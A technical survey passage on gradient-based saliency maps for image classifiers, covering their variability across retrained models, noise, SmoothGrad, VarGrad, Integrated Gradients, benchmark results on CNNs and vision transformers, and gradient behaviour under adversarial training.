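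### What happens when someone retrains the model

Training starts from random weights and usually presents the images in a random order, so two runs can produce models that are about equally accurate but compute different functions.

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much gradient maps change with a network's starting weights and the random choices made during training. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-18, which differed only in these two respects, on 128 by 128 pixel images from Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. All had validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%.

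For each validation image, they computed the logit gradient of every copy, then the mean and standard deviation of each derivative across the copies. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the length of the vector of means divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For example, if an image had one input value and three copies gave derivatives of 3, −1 and 1, the mean would be 1, the standard deviation 1.63 and the ratio 0.61.

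The actual ratio for ResNet-18 was 0.59, so the variation between copies was about 70% larger than what they shared. The experiment was repeated with two other networks and several other methods. SHAP, like LIME, works by removing parts of the image.

| Method | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
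| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 |

If the ratio is r, the maps from two copies have an average cosine similarity of about r²/(1 + r²), where 1 means that they match apart from scale and 0 means that they are unrelated. For the input gradient of ResNet-18, this similarity is about 0.26. The maps do have something in common, because 30 lists of pure noise would give an r of only about 0.18, but one copy's map is a poor guide to another's.

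The comparison somewhat favours Grad-CAM. Input gradients can be positive or negative, so they cancel in the mean when their signs differ between copies. Grad-CAM's final ReLU prevents this. Even pure noise would have a ratio of about 0.68 after a ReLU, higher than that of any input gradient in the table. But Grad-CAM's ratios at the last layer are far above 0.68, so most of its advantage is probably real.

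Starting weights explain only part of the variation between the maps. When Woerl and colleagues gave every copy of ResNet-18 the same starting weights, the ratio rose from 0.69 to 0.83, so random choices during training still made the maps differ a great deal. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because their main experiment, with the same network and dataset, gave a ratio of 0.59 for random starting weights rather than 0.69. In a separate test with small networks and pictures of clothing, wider layers made the maps more consistent, while extra layers, ReLUs and max-pooling made them less consistent. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also found that the effect of randomness in training on the agreement between maps depends on its source.

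Averaging the maps of many copies of the network reduces the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of copies, so 30 copies improve it about 5.5 times. Because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, the averaged map is exactly the logit gradient of a classifier that averages the 30 networks' logits. It does not correctly describe any single network.

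Variation between retrained copies of a model is a problem for some purposes but not others. A hospital that wants to know why its own model flagged a scan needs that model's map, even if a retrained model would give a different one. Woerl and colleagues instead had in mind researchers who study a model's maps to learn which tissue features predict the course of a disease, and for them a pattern that disappears after retraining is weak evidence about the disease.

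### Repeatability in medical imaging

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared maps from separately trained models on chest X-rays. One dataset had 10,675 images for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the other had 14,863 for detecting pneumonia. On each dataset, they trained two copies of the convolutional network InceptionV3 and one of DenseNet121, which has a different architecture. All the models performed well. The two InceptionV3 copies had AUCs of 0.889 and 0.907 for pneumothorax, and 0.936 and 0.940 for pneumonia, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

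They compared maps with SSIM, an index of structural similarity that is 1 for identical images, and used 0.5 as the pass mark. They kept the signs of the derivatives. On both datasets, plain gradients scored below 0.5 between the two copies and between the two architectures. Their score between architectures on the pneumothorax images was 0.169, the lowest of the eight methods. XRAI, which adds up contributions over whole regions of an image, was the most repeatable, with scores between copies of 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia.

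The pass mark of 0.5 is only the midpoint of the scale. Arun and colleagues also measured the similarity between maps of randomly paired X-rays from a single model, which gives a better baseline. For plain gradients on the pneumothorax data, this was 0.239, so maps of the same X-ray from two architectures were less similar than maps of different X-rays from one architecture. For XRAI the baseline was 0.631, so its passing score of 0.643 on these images is barely higher than the similarity between unrelated maps. Its score of 0.836 on the pneumonia data is more meaningful, since the baseline there was 0.646.

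They also compared the methods with U-Net, a network trained to outline the collapsed lung directly. The outputs of two U-Nets had a similarity of 0.976. This score is hard to match because the U-Nets learned from outlines drawn by experts, and because any two mostly blank outlines look alike.

A later glaucoma study, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, compared seven explanation methods across five models of each architecture, trained on different subsets of the data. The median correlations between maps were mostly from 0 to 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and higher for ResNet50 and Xception.

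### Newer evidence on retraining

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends these results beyond ordinary photo classifiers. The most extreme case is *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), which used gradients to select biological measurements related to heat stress in corals. When only the random seed changed, the selections overlapped no more than random ones would, with a stability index of 0.00 to 0.06. When only the training samples changed, the index was 0.13 to 0.30, so the starting weights influenced the selection more than the data did. Because the study had only thirteen samples, these figures show a risk with very small datasets and are not estimates for image classifiers.

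*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examined networks that plan delivery routes, with four training seeds for each version. Gradients from two seeds agreed on the most important stop only about half the time. They agreed more often on the most important family of features, from about 63% of the time for some versions to 95–99% for one.

Coarser summaries of image maps can be stable too. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) divided each map into regions, ranked the regions by average value and combined the rankings over a whole test set. They then correlated the rankings of different models to detect whether a classifier relied on features linked to a person's sex. These correlations were stable across seeds for photos of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. A claim about which region usually matters is therefore more likely to hold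 after retraining than a claim about particular pixels in one image.

Some maps agree well even without such summaries. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports on models trained to predict how authentic people would judge an image to be. Across ten seeds per architecture, Grad-CAM maps were highly consistent within an architecture, and LIME maps had an average correlation of about 0.85. Explanations therefore don't always change as much as the input gradients did for Woerl and colleagues.

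The position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that stability depends on the combination of model and explanation method. The results of Woerl and colleagues fit that view. Among their three networks, ResNet-101 had the least consistent input gradients but the most consistent Grad-CAM maps at the last layer. Anyone who claims that a gradient map will stay similar after retraining therefore has to test the particular kind of model, preferably with several retrained copies.

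### What to record

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use methods like these. Several items have very short answers for a plain gradient map.

| Item | What to report | Answer for a plain gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training context, output and input | Exact weights, target, class and image |
| R2 | Features and display | Pixels, colour rule, signs, scaling and clipping |
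| R3 | Baseline or reference | None |
| R4 | Meaning of a missing feature, or distribution of changes | None |
| R5 | Path or sampling design | None |
| R6 | Mathematical properties | Implementation invariance holds, but the values need not add up to the score |
| R7 | Approximation, seeds and uncertainty | No sampling, only rounding |
| R8 | Sanity check | Result of a test with randomised weights or labels |
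| R9 | Measures of faithfulness and stability | Results, or a statement that nobody measured them |
| R10 | Known failures that may apply | Saturation, noise and sudden jumps |

To redraw a map, another person mainly needs R1 and R2, but in more detail than the checklist requires. R1 covers the architecture and training data, but the retraining experiments show that two models can match on both and still have very different gradients, so the record must identify the exact weights. It should also include the preprocessing, evaluation mode and software versions.

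Even one of the checklist's own examples describes Integrated Gradients on "ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier" without identifying the weights or explaining how to combine the colour channels. Torchvision alone offers two sets of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50, and the standard preprocessing resizes the shorter side of a photo to 256 pixels for one set and 232 for the other.

The following sample record is for the code above. The photo, the software versions and the measured values are invented.

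| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Image | dog.jpg, 1,200 × 800 pixels, file included |
| Model | Torchvision ResNet-50, weights IMAGENET1K_V2, file resnet50-11ad3fa6.pth |
| Mode and precision | Evaluation mode, 32-bit numbers, CPU |
| Software | PyTorch 2.6.0, torchvision 0.21.0, Pillow 11.1.0 |
| Preprocessing | RGB; shorter side resized to 232 pixels (bilinear, antialiased); central 224 × 224 crop; values scaled to 0–1; means (0.485, 0.456, 0.406) subtracted; result divided by (0.229, 0.224, 0.225) |
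| Target | Logit of class 207, golden retriever, which is both the predicted and the true class; probability 0.46 |
| Gradient | With respect to the normalised input; one backward pass; no averaging over crops |
| Colour rule | Maximum magnitude over the three channels |
| Scaling | Divided by the largest value, 0.083; no clipping or smoothing |
| Drawing | Greyscale, black for 0 and white for 1, shown beside the cropped photo |
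| Saved data | map.pt, containing the preprocessed input and the signed gradient |
| Code check | Small changes to 20 input values matched the derivatives within 1% |
| Retrained copies | None, so the map describes only these weights |
| Sanity, faithfulness and stability tests | Not run |
| Known limits | The picture hides signs and colour differences; saturated features may look dark |

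## Noise and localisation on different architectures

A plain gradient map usually looks grainy. Many bright pixels cluster loosely around the object, but many others are scattered over the background, and neighbouring pixels on an even surface such as a wall can have very different derivatives. Changing individual pixels slightly confirms the derivatives, so the grain isn't a computing error. *SmoothGrad* considers two explanations. Either the classifier really depends on scattered pixels, or its derivatives fluctuate so much with tiny changes to the image that their values at any one image mean little.

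### Derivatives that differ between near-identical images

*SmoothGrad* supports the second explanation with an experiment on a correctly classified photo. It adds noise too faint for a person to see, moves from the original to the noisy copy in small steps, and records the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel. The network classifies every image along the way correctly, yet the three derivatives change substantially, even compared with the largest derivative in the image.

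ReLUs make such changes likely because, in a network with many thousands of units, even a tiny step can switch some of them on or off.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, worked out how the effect grows with depth while studying why very deep networks were hard to train. They started with networks simple enough to plot, with random weights, a single input number and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the derivative of the output changed gradually with the input, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

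In a ReLU network with random weights, the derivatives at two different inputs become less correlated as depth increases. Each derivative is a sum over paths from input to output, and a path counts only if every unit on it is on. Suppose that in each layer half the units are on for input A, half for input B, and a quarter for both. Half of the units that are on for A are then also on for B, so after L layers only 1 in 2^L of A's active paths is also active for B. Because random weights make different paths uncorrelated, the correlation between the two derivatives is 1/2^L, which is 0.5 for one layer and 0.001 for ten.

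ResNets and vision transformers both have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These slow this decay because part of the signal bypasses the ReLU. With L layers, the correlation becomes (3/4)^L, or 0.056 for ten layers. If the network also uses batch normalisation, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L. For such a network with 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network multiplies each layer's output by 0.1 before adding it to the input.

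These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the shattering. They also compare one derivative at different inputs, whereas the grain in a map is a difference between pixels at a single input. A connection is still plausible, because if part of each pixel's derivative changes with every tiny change to the input, that part is more or less arbitrary at the image itself, and neighbouring pixels need not share it.

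### Patches and windows

The input gradient of a vision transformer can show regular patterns on top of the noise. The model converts every patch into a token with the same weights, so the backward pass reuses them in every patch. For example, a one-dimensional image might have two pixels per patch, with each token equal to 3 times the first pixel plus the second. If the derivatives at three tokens are 1, 2 and −1, the pixel derivatives are 3, 1, 6, 2, −3 and −1. The first pixel's derivative is always three times the second's, whatever the image shows. Real tokens contain hundreds of numbers, so the pattern varies more from patch to patch, but the gradient in every patch is still a combination of the same weight patterns. The derivatives can also change abruptly at the border between two patches.

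Swin has a second set of borders, between its attention windows. Nishankar and colleagues saw a fine texture aligned with these windows in Swin's gradient maps, but did not measure it.

### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

If the derivatives fluctuate around a meaningful average, one can try to estimate that average. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

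SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ_j g(x + ε_j)

Here g is the input gradient and each ε_j is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

For example, the function x + 0.002·sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.002, but its derivative swings between −1 and 3. With σ = 0.01, the noise covers several ripples, so the expected average derivative is 1, the slope of the underlying line. An average of 50 samples is typically within about 0.2 of 1. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

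*SmoothGrad* recommends a noise level (σ) of 10–20% of the range between the image's lowest and highest values, though the best level varied between images. It reports little visible change beyond 50 samples. These recommendations come from looking at maps, including those for a random sample of 200 images, so they describe what makes a map look clear. The improvement was greatest for objects on uniform backgrounds.

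With enough samples, a SmoothGrad map is the gradient of a classifier that averages the original classifier's logits over noisy copies of the image. Like the averaged map of 30 retrained networks, it therefore doesn't describe the original classifier exactly. At σ = 20% the noise is easy to see, and the original classifier may respond differently to noisy images. The smoother map then partly describes how it behaves on noisy photos.

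VarGrad uses the same noisy copies but computes the variance of each derivative instead of the mean:

VarGrad_i(x) = (1/n) · Σ_j (g_i(x + ε_j) − ḡ_i)²

where ḡ_i is the average derivative for input value i. Suppose three noisy copies give one pixel the derivatives 3, 3 and 3, and another pixel 4, −4 and 0. SmoothGrad gives the pixels 3 and 0, while VarGrad gives them 0 and 10.7. For a linear classifier, whose gradient never changes, a VarGrad map is blank. VarGrad therefore marks the places where the classifier's sensitivity depends on small details of the image, and a bright pixel in it doesn't have the same meaning as one in a gradient map. Nishankar and colleagues describe VarGrad as isolating robust features, which is hard to square with its formula.

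### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but along a straight line from a baseline image x′ to the real image x. Its main purpose is to deal with saturation. For each input value i, Sundararajan and colleagues define it as

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where F is the output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. Software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points.

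The saturated function from earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has a gradient of zero at x = 2. On the line from a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the function rises between 0 and 2.

That agreement holds in general. The values for all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness, which lets users check the approximation. In the example, 20 steps give 0.9 instead of 1, and 200 steps give 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise adding steps if the sum is too far off.

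Integrated Gradients requires a baseline but no choice of layer. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest black, because it contains no objects and usually gives a score near zero. An image of pure noise would also meet those conditions and could give a different map. With a black baseline, a black pixel always receives zero, as it does when one multiplies the gradient by the input. Multiplying by the image can also copy the photo's edges into the map, which makes the map look sharper without showing anything about the classifier.

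The result also depends on the path. Let F be the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line, x1 is always the smaller, so it receives all the credit and the result is (1, 0). If the path instead raises x1 first and then x2, the output doesn't change until x2 rises, and the result is (0, 1). Averaging the results for both orders gives each input 0.5, which is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but conceded that preferring its result here to the Shapley values is somewhat subjective. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under other sets of conditions.

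### A benchmark on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues published a comparison of 13 explanation methods in August 2026. They used the same 1,000 photos from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines, for every method, and explained each network's predicted class. The methods were:

- **Gradient methods:** plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Integrated Gradients, and GradientSHAP, which resembles Integrated Gradients but samples random baselines and adds noise.
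- **Layer-based maps:** Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++.
- **Attention methods:** attention rollout and AttnLRP, on ViT-B/16 only.
- **Methods that alter the image:** a sliding patch, LIME, and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the masks according to the score each one leaves.

The networks were ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and six newer designs. Swin-B, PVT-v2-B2, EfficientViT-B1 and EfficientViT-B2 use the modified forms of attention described earlier (linear attention in EfficientViT's case). MaxViT-S combines attention within blocks with attention across a sparse grid, and MobileViT-v2 combines convolutions with attention.

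One measure of localisation, the pointing game, counts a hit when the brightest pixel in the map falls inside the box around the object. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on three of the networks. But the boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point would score about 0.6. A map also counts as a hit if its brightest pixel is inside the box, even when most of its brightness lies outside.

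Nishankar and colleagues therefore prefer a second measure, the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18 because the object covers that share of the image on average. They computed this score for six methods, but not for Integrated Gradients.

| Network | Plain gradient | Gradient × input | SmoothGrad | VarGrad | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
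|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Swin-B | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
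| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The perfect pointing scores correspond to shares of only 0.51 to 0.60. For an object that covers 18% of a photo, a share of 0.44 means its pixels are on average about 3.6 times as bright as the background, and a share of 0.30 means about twice as bright.

Plain gradients beat a random map on every network, but only slightly on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S. SmoothGrad helped most on those three and on PVT-v2, and hardly at all on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM located objects better than plain gradients on six networks and worse on both EfficientViT models.

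VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks without requiring a choice of layer. Some of this success may come from squaring, because a variance is an average of squares. If an object covers 18% of the image and is twice as bright as the background in the map, it has 0.31 of the map's total brightness. Squaring every pixel makes the object four times as bright as the background and raises its share to 0.47, although the map contains no new information. Comparing VarGrad with a squared gradient map would show how much the noisy copies add.

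Nishankar and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT to linear attention, which lets every position in the final feature map draw on the whole image. The failure was not due to a missing feature map, since the network ends in a 7 by 7 grid like Swin's. In 20 photos, EfficientViT's activations varied about half as much across the grid as Swin's. This fits their explanation, but the sample is small and doesn't show that the flatter activations caused the failure.

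### Rankings that don't carry over

Nishankar and colleagues tested whether the best methods on one network are also the best on another by correlating the rankings of the methods for every pair of networks. The average rank correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean identical rankings. Shuffled rankings gave 0.00. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was 0.17.

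These rankings appear to come from the pointing game, where many methods score nearly the same on ResNet-50, so small differences could reorder them. But rankings by outline score don't seem to agree any better across architectures. For the six methods in the table, the rank correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 is about −0.1. Good results on ResNet-50 are therefore little reason to expect an explanation method to do well on a transformer.

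With only eight networks, the statistical tests could detect only large differences between methods. They did detect SmoothGrad's advantage over plain gradients in the pointing game.

### Stability

The benchmark also measured how much each map changed when the input changed slightly. For each photo, the score is the largest change in the map over three small alterations, so lower is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
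|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.61 | 16.41 | 73.49 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 | 1.68 |

SmoothGrad was more stable than plain gradients on all eight networks, as expected from averaging. VarGrad's score of 73.49 on Swin-B comes mostly from a few photos. Nishankar and colleagues hypothesise that noise has abrupt effects at the edges of Swin's attention windows.

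Attention rollout had the best stability score on ViT-B/16, 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat and scored only 0.64 in the pointing game, close to the score for a random point. A method that produced the same map for every photo would be perfectly stable, so stability is useful only if the map also carries information.

Grad-CAM++ failed for a more specific reason. It replaces Grad-CAM's average derivative with a weight for each position, and computing that weight involves dividing by a number that can be close to zero. The numerator is a second derivative, and the denominator is twice that derivative plus a sum of terms with third derivatives. If the second derivative is 1 and the other terms add up to −1.99, the denominator is 0.01 and the weight is 100. Changing their sum to −2.01 makes the weight −100. Under global attention, where every token affects every other, the sum includes many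 terms of both signs, which can bring the denominator this close to zero.

To check this explanation, Nishankar and colleagues reran Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 100 photos with the same code, changing only the weights. On ViT-B/16, the median score was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, and the worst Grad-CAM++ score was 523. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ produced no usable map for 78 of the photos. On Swin-B and PVT-v2, which restrict or reduce attention, the two methods had the same median score.

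Grad-CAM's average on ViT-B/16 also fell from 1.94 to 0.27 in the repeat. The two runs used different software, and Nishankar and colleagues note that the score depends on the software and the target layer. The Grad-CAM figures in the tables therefore apply to one implementation.

### A faithfulness score close to chance

A map is faithful if it reflects what the classifier uses. The benchmark tested this by replacing 224 randomly chosen input values at a time and correlating the change in the output with the brightness of the map at those places. If the map is faithful, replacing values where it is bright should change the output more.

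The average correlations for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). The experiment's settings probably explain much of this. Each trial altered less than half a percent of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, and there were only 20 trials per photo. With 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, chance alone gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the actual standard deviations were 0.22 to 0.25. The result therefore shows that this test of faithfulness was weak, not that the methods are equally faithful.

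A second faithfulness score, computed by replacing pixels in steps of 448, came closer to separating the methods, but the result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Plain gradients scored highest on four of the eight networks and had a negative score on ViT-B/16.

The benchmark also used only one random seed, although several of its methods and scores depend on random samples. Nishankar and colleagues do not report how many noisy copies SmoothGrad and VarGrad used or how strong the noise was, so nobody can reproduce those two columns exactly. They acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of architecture from that of network size, which ranges from about 9 million to 88 million parameters.

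### Computing cost

The number of passes through the network is the best indicator of how much computation a method needs. The times below are Nishankar and colleagues' per-photo averages across the networks.

| Method | Work per map | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One forward and one backward pass | 32 ms |
| SmoothGrad | One of each per noisy copy, often 50 | 21 ms |
| VarGrad | The same as SmoothGrad | 40 ms |
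| Integrated Gradients | One of each per step, often 20–300 | 480 ms |
| Grad-CAM | One forward pass and part of a backward pass | 27 ms |
| RISE | Thousands of forward passes | 670 ms |
| LIME | One forward pass per altered image | 1,488 ms |
| Sliding patch | One forward pass per patch position | 11,011 ms |

SmoothGrad can't really be faster than a plain gradient, because even a single noisy copy needs the same two passes. The times are reliable only as orders of magnitude. Most gradient methods and Grad-CAM take tens of milliseconds, Integrated Gradients, RISE and LIME take roughly a second, and the sliding patch takes about ten seconds. If one gradient takes 30 ms, 50 noisy copies take about 1.5 seconds in sequence, or less if the graphics processor runs them in parallel.

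### Larger models

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (May 2026), Cedro and Chlebus studied the effect of model size, a question the benchmark left open. They compared 11 models with 7 to 303 million parameters from the ResNet, DenseNet and vision transformer families. They trained or fine-tuned each model three times on each of three datasets, then applied five explanation methods. The datasets were chest X-rays of COVID patients, photos of pets, and chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung.

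The main score uses an outline of the animal or the diseased area. If the outline contains K pixels, the score is the share of the map's K brightest pixels that fall inside it. A random map's score is therefore about equal to the share of the image inside the outline.

| Dataset | Random level | Plain gradient, all models | Grad-CAM, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID | 0.18 | 0.25–0.30 | 0.20–0.35 |
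| Pets | 0.30 | 0.32–0.37 | 0.31–0.46 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.014 | 0.014–0.033 | 0.009–0.024 |

Larger models did not have consistently better maps. Cedro and Chlebus made 90 comparisons between models of different sizes within a family, using this score and a second one that takes the signs of the map into account. The largest model was best in 11 comparisons. Another 31 showed a significant difference, but a smaller model equalled or beat the largest. The remaining 48 showed no significant difference, and most of the effects found were small. Pretraining on a large dataset helped in 15 of 60 comparisons.

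The second score was of little use for plain gradients because on every model and dataset it stayed within 0.005 of 0.5, the value for a random map.

On the pet images, most of the models separated the classes almost perfectly, with AUCs of at least 0.98, yet their plain gradients were only slightly better than chance at locating the animal. For the collapsed lung, AUCs ranged from 0.77 to 0.87 and every localisation score was close to zero, though some plain gradient maps scored about twice the random level. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may rely on something outside the marked area. They also note that the outlines cover 1.4% of the image on average, so a small error in position is enough to miss.

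The Grad-CAM results for the vision transformers deserve less weight. Cedro and Chlebus took the feature map from a normalisation step in the last block, after attention. In a standard ViT, the patch tokens receive no gradient there, as the earlier two-patch calculation showed. The Grad-CAM scores of both transformers were indeed close to the random level on all three datasets.

### Why localisation is not faithfulness

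All these localisation scores compare the map with the object, not with the classifier. A program that outlined the main object in every photo would get a nearly perfect score without running the classifier.

A faithful map can also score badly. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water, and the outline score would count that as an error. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this objection to box scores, citing an image of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf beneath it. A low score could therefore mean that the map is wrong, or that it correctly shows the classifier using the background.

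A map can be bright on the object even when the classifier relies on the wrong feature. The classifier that identified nurses partly by their hairstyles would have done well on an outline score, since hair is part of the person. Two maps can also have the same share of their brightness inside the outline but highlight different parts of the object, such as the head and the tail. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

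Localisation scores are still useful when there is independent evidence of what the classifier relies on, as with networks trained to respond to a hidden watermark. Without such evidence, one has to change the image and see how the classifier responds. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that a plausible heatmap is not enough. They test whether the highlighted regions alone restore the prediction, and whether removing them destroys it.

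## Comparing models by their loss gradients

A method that works the same way on every architecture is most useful for comparing models. One can compare the loss gradients of a ResNet and a Swin transformer pixel by pixel if both networks take images of the same size. Most such comparisons have been between ordinary models and adversarially trained ones.

### The first comparisons

Adversarial training adds a step to ordinary training. Before each update of the weights, the program looks for a small change to the image that raises the loss as much as possible. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. In symbols, it minimises the average over the training images of

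max over δ of loss(x + δ), with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every input value i

where x is the image, δ is the change and ε is the limit on it. The search usually follows the loss gradient. It moves every input value a small step in the direction given by the sign of its derivative, cuts off any change larger than ε, and repeats. This procedure is called projected gradient descent, or PGD.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, drew the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained models for handwritten digits, small photos from the CIFAR-10 dataset and a subset of ImageNet. For the photos, they clipped the derivatives to within three standard deviations of the mean and rescaled them to between 0 and 1, with no other processing. The ordinary models' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained models followed the visible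 edges of the objects.

They judged the maps by eye and called the experiments exploratory, but a second test depended less on how they displayed the gradients. They ran PGD with a much larger perturbation limit than in training, so that it could change the images visibly. The resulting images looked like noisy copies of the originals for the ordinary models, but often looked like examples of another class for the adversarially trained ones.

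Later researchers named these image-like derivatives perceptually aligned gradients and began using them. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, uses adversarially trained networks to find realistic changes to an image that would alter a classifier's decision. The same property can be a privacy risk. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct training data from a model, and reports that the gradients these attacks follow generally had more recognisable structure in more robust models.

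### Gradient size on ResNet and Swin

In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared publicly available models of three architectures on 10,000 ImageNet photos. Gradient size here means the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient for the true class. The attack could change each input value by up to 4/255 of the brightness range.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Average gradient size |
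|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.35% | 0.00% | 3,013 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 63.99% | 34.96% | 57 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 84.84% | 0.00% | 3,892 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.86% | 56.16% | 37 |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 86.13% | 0.00% | 2,408 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.53% | 59.56% | 34 |

Within each architecture, the ordinary model's gradients were 53 to 104 times as large as the other model's. For models trained the same way, average gradient size differed by less than a factor of two between architectures, so it depended far more on training than on architecture.

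They also measured how closely the gradients resemble edges. For each photo, they correlated the logarithm of edge strength (how strongly brightness changes at each pixel) with the logarithm of the gradient's magnitude. The average correlation was −0.44 for an ordinary Swin transformer and +0.57 for an adversarially trained one. The ordinary model's gradient was therefore largest in flat areas such as sky or walls.

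### Penalising the gradient

If small gradients go with robustness, one could train for small gradients directly. Suppose an attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues added this quantity to the training objective:

0.8 · loss + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · Σ_i |∂loss/∂x_i|

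Here σ is the standard deviation used in preprocessing, and dividing ε by σ converts it to the units of the normalised image. Training uses only unaltered photos.

A Swin transformer trained this way kept 51.58% accuracy under attack, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training and zero for ordinary training. Its accuracy on unaltered photos was 77.78%, slightly above the adversarially trained model's 77.20%. Each training step needed five passes through the network instead of eight.

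Earlier studies had found such penalties much weaker than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the difference to the activation function. They replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50 with GeLU or SiLU, which are similar but smooth, and trained each version with both methods.

| Activation | Accuracy under attack, gradient penalty | Accuracy under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
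| ReLU | 6.82% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 30.00% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 30.58% | 33.40% |

To reduce the penalty, the optimiser uses the derivatives of the input gradient with respect to the weights. In a ReLU network, the input gradient changes partly in jumps, when units switch on or off, and these derivatives don't include the jumps. Smooth activations remove this problem. Many vision transformers already use them, which helps to explain why the penalty works on Swin.

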